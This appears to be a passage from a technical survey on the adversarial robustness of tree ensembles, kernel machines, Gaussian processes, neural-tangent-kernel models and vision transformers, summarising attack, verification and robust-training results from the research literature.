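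Later exact measurements suggest that trees are also far more fragile on all ten digits. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) reports an average smallest L2 perturbation on MNIST of 0.043 for boosted trees and 0.018 for a random forest. The second figure is equivalent to changing 21 pixels by one step each on the 0–255 scale. The exact average for 1-nearest-neighbour was 1.49, and Gilmer and colleagues found errors in an ordinary convolutional network at an average distance of 1.3 from test digits. The images and training differed between these studies, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 30 or more.

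### Guarantees without the full search

The exact program can be slow, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, looked for faster guarantees against L-infinity attacks. In a single tree, each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the smallest perturbation is the distance from the input to the nearest box with a different label. The time needed to compute it grows linearly with the number of nodes.

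In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, and a combination of leaves is possible only if their boxes share a point. If every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a point, so Chen and colleagues can draw a graph in which each leaf within the attacker's reach is a node and lines join leaves whose boxes overlap. Every possible combination is a clique, a set of nodes all joined to one another, with one node from each tree. When the number of features is fixed, an algorithm can search these cliques in polynomial time.

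With many features, the algorithm computes only a lower bound on the smallest perturbation. It finds the highest leaf value within the attacker's reach in each tree and adds these values up. If a positive score would change the label, a negative total proves that no attack within that reach can succeed. This test is too pessimistic because the highest leaf value in one tree may require a dark pixel while the highest in another requires the same pixel to be bright. The algorithm therefore merges small groups of trees, keeps only the compatible combinations of leaves within each group, and repeats the test. It can stop after any round with a valid guarantee.

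For an ordinary boosted model on ten-class MNIST, the guaranteed radius averaged 0.011, or about three steps on the 0–255 scale. The exact average was the same to three decimals, though Chen and colleagues computed it for only 50 images instead of 500. Computing the guaranteed radius took 5 seconds per image, and solving the exact program took 367 seconds. On HIGGS, a large collection of particle-physics data, the guaranteed radius took 1.3 seconds and the exact program took 68 minutes. The guaranteed radius there was 79% of the exact distance. Across the nine ordinary models, the lowest percentage was 66%.

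### Searching among combinations of leaves

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh approached the smallest perturbation from above with a faster attack. It starts from an input that the ensemble already misclassifies and notes which leaf that input reaches in each tree. It then does the following:

1. List the possible combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree.
2. Discard those that the ensemble classifies correctly.
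3. Among the rest, move to the combination whose box is closest to the original input.
4. Repeat until no such move brings the example closer.

Each step takes little compute, because the attack can update the score by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new one. It also needs to consider only the trees whose thresholds keep the current example from moving closer to the original.

On the ten-class MNIST model, the attack found an average L-infinity perturbation of 0.029 in 0.24 seconds per image. The exact program found 0.014 in 375 seconds, again on only 50 images. SignOPT and HopSkipJump, general-purpose attacks that use only the predicted label, did much worse, averaging 0.195 and 0.117. Cube, an earlier random-search attack for tree ensembles that uses the model's scores, reached 0.056.

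An evaluator who relied on SignOPT would therefore overestimate this model's robustness by a factor of about 14. Such label-only attacks move along the decision boundary in small steps, and a tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat faces that meet at corners. To reach a closer point, the attacker may first have to go around a corner that lies farther from the original image. The leaf attack can jump directly to the closer point. On random forests, it matched the exact L2 average to three decimals on six of the nine datasets.

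### Gradient estimates on security classifiers

Estimating a gradient from queries doesn't solve the problem either. The ZOO attack does this by changing one feature at a time slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) compares ZOO with Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, on random forests and on boosted trees trained with XGBoost. The table gives accuracy averaged over L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature. UNSW-NB15 is a dataset of network traffic.

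| Data and model | Unaltered inputs | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |

On the phishing data, ZOO had almost no effect on XGBoost because most of its small test changes crossed no threshold. Square Attack's larger random changes can cross thresholds. A lack of queries does not explain the difference. On this data, ZOO made 980 queries per input at each budget by the paper's formula, compared with 150 for Square Attack, and ten times as many ZOO steps made no difference. The masking was less complete on UNSW-NB15, where the paper's table gives 0.886 for ZOO on XGBoost, although its discussion gives 0.97 to 0.99 for all four datasets it covers.

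These attacks could change every feature freely, but many phishing features take only two or three values, and some traffic features are functions of others. A real attacker may therefore be unable to exploit part of the measured weakness.

Trees can be robust when the attacker is more tightly restricted. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested intrusion detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, another collection of network traffic, and limited what the attacker could change. At the largest budget, 0.5, a random forest and an XGBoost model still detected 99.3% and 99.2% of attacks under a search designed for trees. The researchers had expected the trees to do worse, so they also ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program, which confirmed that the trees were robust under those limits. They could not explain why. The result means that being a tree ensemble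 does not by itself make a model fragile on every dataset.

### Glitches

Some label changes near an input are legitimate, because the true boundary between the classes has to be somewhere. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for a more suspicious pattern called a glitch, in which the output changes and then changes back as one feature rises slightly. Their example is an admissions model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

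They searched for both kinds of instability around 2,200 test points of a published boosted model. The label could change within the small budget at 258 of the points. At 35 of these, nearby training examples also had different labels, so a change was to be expected. At 137, the nearby examples all had the same label, and 86 had no nearby examples to check. The same search found only 34 glitches.

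Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and rose again over a tiny range of a feature that measures deformed cell outlines. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce but have not tested this.

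### Training more robust trees

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried adversarial training on their boosted trees. Boosting adds one tree at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. In every round, they altered up to 28 pixels of each training image to make the current ensemble as wrong as possible, and trained the next tree on both the original and the altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million adversarial examples. The final model had lower test error than the ordinary one, 0.20% instead of 0.25%, although it needed deeper trees.

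In L0, the hardened model seemed even more robust than the support vector machine, but in L1, L2 and L-infinity it was more fragile than the ordinary boosted trees. The solver had not finished with the hardened model after a day, so the distances reported for that model are only upper bounds. The losses are therefore more certain than the gain, since the true distances can't be larger than the reported ones and may be smaller.

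Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest that the method failed because boosting never revises its early trees, which remain weak points. This doesn't explain why the method helped in L0. The choice of norm probably matters too, because the training examples had large changes in a few pixels, while an L-infinity attacker makes small changes in every pixel. Linear models trained against L-infinity attacks had the opposite weakness.

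Chen and colleagues instead changed how each tree chooses its splits. An ordinary learner tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the training examples, even if the examples lie very close to it. In their ten-point example, the best ordinary split classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can push every point across it. A split on the other feature classifies seven correctly, and all seven remain correct under attack. Tsipras and colleagues built the same choice between a robust feature and a more accurate but fragile one into their artificial problem.

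Their method scores each split by its worst result when the attacker can move any example within $\epsilon$ of the threshold to the other side. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, so for boosted trees they check only four cases: the attacker moves nothing, moves all the nearby examples to the left, moves them all to the right, or moves each one to the opposite side.

On twos and sixes, with the same number of trees as Kantchelian and colleagues used, the exact average L-infinity distance rose from 0.064 for the ordinary model to 0.315 for the robust one, while accuracy went from 99.8% to 99.7%. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh report that the exact average L2 distance also rose, from 0.183 to 0.762. On all ten digits, accuracy stayed at 98.0%, and the average L-infinity distance measured with a label-only attack rose about fivefold, from 0.070 to 0.367. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based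 Models* gives exact averages of 0.011 and 0.264, a 24-fold improvement. The attack understated the benefit because it greatly overestimated the ordinary model's robustness.

These results suggest that tree ensembles are fragile on digits because of how they are trained, since robust ensembles exist but ordinary training does not produce them. The results were weaker on other data. On cod-rna, a biological dataset with eight features, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0% while the exact distance rose only from 0.034 to 0.054.

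*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compares eight methods on six tabular datasets, using the exact program to measure accuracy under attack. The table gives median results for six of the methods on a fraud-detection dataset of financial transactions. Groot is a faster way to choose robust splits, and Robust Boost builds robustness into the boosting loss.

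| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.20 |
| Random forest with Groot | 77% | 76% | 2.51 |
| Random forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | 76% | 73% | 2.20 |
| Boosted trees with Chen and colleagues' splits | 74% | 41% | 3.14 |
| Robust Boost | 78% | 78% | 2,823 |

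Gerlach and colleagues conclude that Chen and colleagues' boosted trees did not improve robustness, but they report a higher median for these trees than for ordinary boosting on five of the six datasets. They also warn that a model can appear robust because it usually predicts the most common label.

The budget in this test was only 0.00015, chosen so that an attack would fool an ordinary forest on about 10% of the inputs it normally got right, yet the forest in the table lost nearly all its accuracy. Its settings may be part of the reason, since on the larger or more complex datasets, smaller perturbations were enough to fool forests with deeper trees, while the number of trees made little difference.

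Boosted trees were the quickest to verify, and most forests took about ten times as long. The two efficient robust forests, Groot and the one with Chen and colleagues' splits, took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Anyone who tunes such a model for robustness has to repeat the verification for every candidate setting.

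## Attack experiments on kernel machines, Gaussian processes and infinitely wide networks

Kernel machines, unlike tree ensembles, have a gradient that an attacker can follow. But it can be so small, or point in such an unhelpful direction, that a gradient attack fails on a model that other attacks can fool.

### Early attacks

Some of the first gradient attacks targeted support vector machines. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers to detect malicious PDF files from keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing content could corrupt the file.

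Biggio and colleagues found that adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Machines with a Gaussian kernel were harder to evade. Small neural networks seemed much more robust than either, but the attack on them had stopped after a few steps because their scores were nearly flat away from the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards regions where harmless files are common. The new attack evaded the networks far more often and also did better against a Gaussian machine. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the same approach and notes that earlier research on evasion had left out most nonlinear classifiers.

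Goodfellow and colleagues tested a related model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit responds strongly only to inputs near its centre. On MNIST with $\epsilon$ = 0.25, their one-step attack gave it an error rate of 55.4%, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. The RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered images but only 1.2% on its mistakes. They called such networks naturally immune in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. This low confidence could warn a user, but it does not prevent the errors.

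### The predictor and its gradient

A kernel machine computes the score

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are training examples and the $\alpha_i$ are learned weights. Some versions add a constant. With more than two labels, each label has its own weights. For the Gaussian kernel $K(x,x_i) = e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, the gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \alpha_i K(x,x_i)\,(x-x_i).$$

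The length scale $\sigma$ sets how far a training example's influence reaches. The Laplacian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x_i\|/\sigma}$, is less smooth than the Gaussian kernel. It has a sharp peak at each training example and declines more slowly far away. Both belong to the Matérn family, whose smoothness parameter $\nu$ is 1/2 for the Laplacian kernel and infinite for the Gaussian.

The table gives the length of the gradient from a single training example with weight 1 at a distance of 5.

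| Length scale | Gaussian kernel | Laplacian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.000019 | 0.0067 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.000091 |

Projected gradient descent under an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so tiny gradients don't hinder the attack unless the computer rounds them to zero. Gradients that point in the wrong direction are harder to deal with.

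### Gradient descent in the wrong direction

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) trained Gaussian support vector machines on pairs of MNIST digits and varied the length scale. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label within 30 steps. The results for turning threes into fours were as follows.

| Length scale | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Attack success |
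|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% |
| 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% |

The attack always succeeded on linear machines. When the kernel has a short length scale, the gradient moves an image away from nearby examples of its own class but not necessarily towards the other class, so the image can end up in the empty space between the classes. Han and Rubinstein found that success was closely related to the share of support vectors (the training examples with nonzero weight) that had a support vector of the opposite class within about 2.8 length scales.

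For problems with more than two classes, they tried following the gradient of $f_1/f_2$, the ratio of the highest score to the second highest. Suppose each score comes from a single training example, $x_1$ or $x_2$, with a positive weight. The logarithm of the ratio then has the gradient

$$\nabla \log\frac{f_1}{f_2} = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sigma^2},$$

so lowering the ratio moves the image in the direction from $x_1$ to $x_2$, however small the scores are.

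On all ten MNIST digits with a length scale of 1, this raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%. The average L1 change was about 18, slightly less than the 19 to 21 that the same attack needed against linear machines. The linear machines were less accurate, which can make a model look harder to fool. Even so, the short length scale clearly did not provide the robustness that the first attack suggested.

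The ratio attack doesn't work for two classes, because one score is the negative of the other, so the results for pairs of digits have still not been tested with a better attack. The ratio attack also worked less well on USPS, a set of digits from envelopes, where the second score was always negative, but it still succeeded on 71.2% of images, compared with 38.2% for ordinary gradient descent.

### Kernel machines and neural networks on the same data

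Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. They trained kernel machines with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels using three losses: squared error (kernel ridge regression), logistic loss (kernel logistic regression) and hinge loss (support vector machines). They compared these with fully connected networks, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a much larger one (WideResNet-28-10).

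Most of the tests used Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST with more test digits). Yadav and colleagues chose each model's settings for accuracy on unaltered images. They then ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent and, separately, AutoAttack's gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, which is one of its four parts, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. The table gives percentage accuracy under projected gradient descent for models without adversarial training.

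| Model | Fashion-MNIST, unaltered | Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, unaltered | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.02 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.05 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
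| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |

On Fashion-MNIST, every kernel machine in the table did much better under attack than either network. On KMNIST, both networks did better than the kernel machines at an attack budget of 8/255, and the Laplacian machines did better only at larger budgets. The Gaussian support vector machine did worse than LeNet at every KMNIST budget shown.

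That last result agrees with Wang, who concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". According to Yadav and colleagues, Wang tested support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels. They say that those with Gaussian kernels are robust when properly tuned, but the results from their own support vector machine suggest that this depends on the dataset and the loss.

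In their most striking result, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at a budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. The test budget was 2.5 times the 16/255 used to train both networks.

Other machines with Gaussian kernels did far worse at that budget. Ridge regression kept 12.5% accuracy, and the support vector machine kept 16.2% according to the paper's text but 3.9% according to its table. The Gaussian kernel alone therefore does not explain the 73.4%, and the difference must come from the loss, the training procedure or the chosen length scale.

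One possible explanation is that the logistic model was only lightly fitted. If gradient descent starts from zero, its first step gives every training example of a class the same weight, so the model compares an image's average similarity to each class's examples. This is the kernel version of the nearest-average classifier that Tanay and Griffin used as their reference for linear models. Further training concentrates on difficult examples and can bring the boundary closer to the data. Yadav and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the model's lower accuracy on unaltered images, which was 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.5% on QMNIST, compared with 90.5% and 98.9% for LeNet.

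Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest successful perturbation for individual images by repeating the attack at different budgets. On 423 KMNIST images, the median for kernel logistic regression was nearly twice that of the adversarially trained networks. These estimates are upper bounds. Kantchelian and colleagues' estimate for a Gaussian support vector machine, which made it look the hardest to fool of their seven models, was also an upper bound.

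The advantage was smaller on photographs. Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four, by up to 4%. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under L2 attack and better under L-infinity attack. (Elsewhere, the paper describes kernel machines as consistently more robust than both kinds of network on CIFAR-10.)

Results on tabular data were mixed. Under an attack that respects constraints between features, kernel ridge regression kept 85.9% accuracy on a bank-marketing dataset at the largest attack budget, compared with 64.6% for a fully connected network. On Adult, a census dataset, the network kept 60.0% and kernel ridge regression 40.0%. These figures exclude altered examples that broke the constraints.

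### Adversarial training of kernel machines

For a linear model, the worst L-infinity perturbation moves the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and $w$ is the gradient of the score. Yadav and colleagues extend this to kernel machines by approximating the score as linear near each training example. For two classes, they minimize the sum of

$$L(f(x_i), y_i) + \epsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$$

over the training examples, plus a penalty on the size of $f$. The solution needs a derivative of the kernel at each training example as well as the kernel itself.

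The resulting model was the most robust of those compared image by image. On KMNIST, its accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 86.3% at 8/255. Training it on ten classes took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression. The approximation controls the slope only at the training examples, so it does not guarantee a stable score throughout the perturbation budget. Flattening the score at those examples could also make gradient attacks less effective without moving the decision boundary much.

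### Feature learning

An ordinary kernel machine measures distance in the same way throughout training. A recursive feature machine instead learns which directions matter. After each round of training, it computes the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

and multiplies every input by $\sqrt{M}$ before applying the kernel in the next round. This stretches the directions in which the score changes fastest, so a small perturbation along one of them now counts as a larger move.

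The effect was clearest on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Feature learning raised a Gaussian machine's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5%, but lowered its accuracy under attack from 34.4% to 21.3% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and from 15.8% to 2.3% at 40/255. On several datasets, Laplacian machines also became less robust with more rounds of feature learning. This pattern fits a data-level explanation if some of the learned features are predictive but fragile. However, the SVHN machines had a length scale of 0.05, the shortest of the eight in the search, so the Gaussian machine's robustness before feature learning may be partly due to weak gradients.

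### Gradient masking in random features

Evaluating a kernel machine takes one kernel computation for every training example with nonzero weight, which is slow on large datasets. A random-feature classifier approximates the kernel with a fixed number of random waves and fits a linear model to them. The wave frequencies come from a Gaussian distribution for a Gaussian kernel and from a Cauchy distribution for a Laplacian kernel. The Cauchy distribution produces some extremely high frequencies.

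A wave such as $\cos(10{,}000\,t)$ has a slope of up to 10,000, but the slope changes sign about every 0.0003 units. The slope can therefore dominate the gradient while giving almost no information about the effect of a useful step.

To check for this, Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from outputs alone. It changes every pixel up or down at random by a small amount $a$, then measures the loss in that direction and in the opposite one. With $m$ random vectors $\Delta^{(j)}$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, the estimate is

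$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+a\Delta^{(j)}) - L(x-a\Delta^{(j)})}{2a}\,\Delta^{(j)}.$$

On KMNIST, a Laplacian classifier with 50,000 random features gave the following accuracies.

| L-infinity budget | Projected gradient descent | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

Under projected gradient descent alone, this classifier appeared almost as robust at 40/255 as the Gaussian logistic regression that kept 73.4% accuracy, but SPSA reduced its accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. Projected gradient descent did not overstate the robustness of Gaussian random features in this way. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, they kept 42.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 49.2% under SPSA, and they became more robust as the number of features increased.

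### Whether a short length scale makes a model robust

Yadav and colleagues found that Laplacian kernel machines with shorter length scales were generally less accurate on unaltered images but more accurate under strong attack. For Gaussian kernel machines, the pattern varied by dataset. Less smooth kernels also did better under attack on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN. All these tests used projected gradient descent, so differences in how well the attack worked could be mistaken for differences in robustness.

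A short length scale can make a kernel machine more robust by making it behave like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose the nearest training example is at distance 5 from an input and the nearest example of another class is at distance 5.5. With a Gaussian length scale of 5, the kernel value for the nearer example is only 1.1 times the other. With a length scale of 0.5, it is about 36,000 times as large, so the nearest example determines the label unless the weights differ enormously or the model has a constant term. The machine then has nearly the same boundary as 1-nearest-neighbour, along with the robustness that comes from the distance between the classes.

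The measurements for Laplacian ridge regression are plausible by this standard. On QMNIST, its accuracy was 89.6% at a budget of 0.078 and 61.8% at 0.125. The exact figure for 1-nearest-neighbour on MNIST, 72.9% at 0.1, falls between these two.

A short length scale can also make an attack fail without moving the decision boundary, as the ratio attack showed. Yadav and colleagues found that SPSA was weaker than projected gradient descent on every model they tested except the Laplacian random-feature classifiers, and concluded that the other models do not mask their gradients. But SPSA would usually be weaker even if both attacks were failing, because it averaged only 16 random directions per step, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. With 784 pixels, an average of 16 directions has a cosine of only about 0.14 with the true gradient.

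SPSA also requires the loss to change measurably between its two test points. Yadav and colleagues moved each pixel by at most 0.001. In the earlier example with a Gaussian length scale of 1 and a training example at distance 5, this typically changes the loss by about 4 × 10⁻⁸. If the model assigns roughly equal probability to each of ten classes, its loss is about 2.3. Single-precision numbers near that value are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the two computed losses would usually be identical. SPSA can therefore handle rapid, small fluctuations in the loss, but it doesn't help where the loss is nearly flat.

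Yadav and colleagues report SPSA results for Gaussian kernel logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but not on KMNIST, where the model kept 73.4% accuracy under attack. A more informative test would use an attack that does not rely on differences in the loss. It could follow the ratio of two scores, move the image straight towards training examples of other classes, or use only the predicted labels, as the Boundary Attack does. Until someone tries these attacks on the KMNIST model, 73.4% is only an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, and the true value may be far lower.

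### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a kernel method that gives an uncertainty along with each score. Before training, it treats the scores at different inputs as jointly Gaussian, with the kernel as their covariance. Suppose it then learns from labels $y = \pm 1$, which it models as scores plus noise of variance $\lambda$. Its average prediction is

$$f(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y,$$

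where $k(x)$ holds the similarities between $x$ and the training examples, and $K$ holds the similarities among the examples themselves. This is the same formula as kernel ridge regression. If the sign of the average prediction determines the label, any attack that fools one also fools the other.

What the Gaussian process adds is the variance of its prediction,

$$s^2(x) = K(x,x) - k(x)^\top (K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(x).$$

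The labels do not appear in this formula, so the variance measures how well the training inputs cover the area around $x$, whether or not their labels agree. With one noiseless training example and a Gaussian kernel, the variance is 0.01 at a tenth of a length scale from the example, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two.

An attacker can change the predicted label without raising the model's uncertainty much if the perturbation is short compared with the kernel's length scale $\sigma$. For a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 1 before training, an L2 perturbation of length $t$ can raise the predictive standard deviation by at most $t/\sigma$. On a 784-pixel image, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 0.88, so with a length scale of 10 the standard deviation can rise by at most 0.09. A shorter length scale makes the attack easier to notice, but it also makes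 the model uncertain about ordinary images not close to any training example.

The same reasoning gives a formal guarantee for the label. A kernel implicitly represents each input as a vector $\phi(x)$ with $K(x,z) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(z)$, and the score is linear in that vector. With a Gaussian kernel, moving the input by $t$ moves $\phi(x)$ by at most $t/\sigma$. By the dual-norm formula for linear models, the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label is therefore at least

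$$\frac{\sigma |f(x)|}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j K(x_i,x_j)}}.$$

This bound can be computed without running an attack, but it can be very loose. With two training examples 10 apart, weights of 1 and −1, and a length scale of 1, the boundary is 5 away from each example, but the bound guarantees a distance of only 0.71. With 60,000 examples whose influences barely overlap and whose weights are all 1 or −1, the guaranteed distance at a training example shrinks to 0.004, however far apart the classes are. Tighter guarantees have to use the positions of the training examples near the input.

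### The neural tangent kernel

Some neural networks also behave like kernel machines. Suppose a network takes one small training step on an example $x'$ with squared-error loss. Its output at another input $x$ changes in proportion to the error at $x'$ and to

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x;w)\cdot\nabla_w f(x';w),$$

where $w$ holds the network's weights. This function is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much learning from one input affects the output at another.

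The kernel $\Theta$ normally changes as the network learns. In the limit of infinite width, with suitable starting weights and small training steps, the kernel stays fixed, and the average trained network becomes a kernel machine with weights $\alpha = \Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels.

For a simple two-layer network with ReLU units, the kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle $\theta$ between them:

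$$\Theta(x,x') = \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right)x\cdot x'.$$

This kernel has no length scale to shorten. Doubling an image's brightness doubles its similarity to every other image, whereas with a Gaussian kernel, similarity decreases as the distance between images grows.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this kernel to attack networks without access to their weights. The attacker needs the architecture and the training data, from which the formula gives the infinitely wide network's prediction $f_t$ at any time $t$ in training. For two classes, the adversarial example is

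$$\tilde{x} = x - y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f_t(x)).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method applied to the kernel machine. It is training-free in that the attacker never trains a substitute network.

The kernel-based attack was tested on two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, trained on MNIST at $\epsilon$ = 0.3 and on cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The kernel's gradients closely matched those of the networks throughout training. By the end of training, examples built from the kernel reduced the networks' accuracy to 0%, as did examples built from the networks themselves. The architecture and the data were therefore enough to predict where these networks would fail, whatever their random starting weights.

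However, Tsilivis and Kempe froze the second layer and used a small learning rate to keep the networks in the lazy regime, where the kernel barely changes. Ordinary networks usually leave that regime, so the 0% result does not show that the same attack would work on them.

### Robust and non-robust features of the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe also used the kernel to look for the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had proposed. They split the matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which divides the final prediction into a sum of features:

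$$f(x) = \sum_i f^{(i)}(x), \qquad f^{(i)}(x) = \lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i v_i^\top Y.$$

Each feature is itself a classifier. Here, a feature counts as useful if it classifies new images better than chance, and as robust if it keeps some accuracy under attacks aimed directly at it.

Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others were useful but failed completely under attack, and their gradients looked like noise. The results were similar for kernels from several fully connected and convolutional architectures. This supports the explanation that the vulnerability comes from the data, although all the kernel models were trained on the same images with the same kind of regression.

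Gradient descent learns features with large eigenvalues first, so a network in the lazy regime starts with mostly robust features and later adds fragile ones that improve its clean accuracy. Keeping only the most robust features afterwards gave some robustness on cars and aeroplanes, but on ten-class MNIST, no selection of features was both reasonably accurate and robust.

Tsilivis and Kempe compared adversarial and ordinary training of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, the kernel changed faster at first, settled much earlier, and put more of its weight on the 20 largest eigenvalues, where robust features tend to be. The architecture was the same, so the training method determined how much the network relied on those features.

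## Matched comparisons of convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers tend to train convolutional networks and vision transformers differently, so a gap in robustness between them can come from the training or the architecture. Transformers were more robust in early comparisons. Researchers later compared models of similar size, with training that suited each class, and found much smaller differences.

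### How the two classes differ

In a convolutional network, information needs many layers to cross an image. Attention has no such limit. A typical transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In each attention layer, it computes three vectors for every patch: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Patch $i$ then receives an average of all the values, in which patch $j$ has the weight

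$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A single patch can therefore influence all the others in one layer.

Convolutional networks and transformers also differ in ways unrelated to attention. Older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input passes zero. Transformers use GELU units, whose slope changes smoothly because they output $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. ResNets normalize each feature using a whole batch of images, while transformers normalize each patch's representation separately. The stem, meaning the first layers, also differs, since a patch stem applies one linear map to separate squares of the image, while a convolutional stem applies several layers of small overlapping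 filters.

Transformers also need different training. Developers usually train them with heavy data augmentation, such as blending two training images or pasting part of one onto another, and with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Developers also often pretrain them on datasets larger than ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Newer designs combine features of both architectures. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with GELU activations, a patch stem and the layer normalization used in transformers. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image.

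### Ordinary training

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, attacked ordinarily trained models with an L-infinity budget of one level on the 0–255 pixel scale. Among models trained only on ImageNet, transformers were more robust than ResNets of similar size. Among models pretrained on a dataset about ten times as large, ResNets did better against the fast gradient sign method and transformers did better against projected gradient descent. The projected gradient descent attack was weak because it took only eight steps of one-eighth of a level. If it starts from the original image, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only when every step moves it in the same direction.

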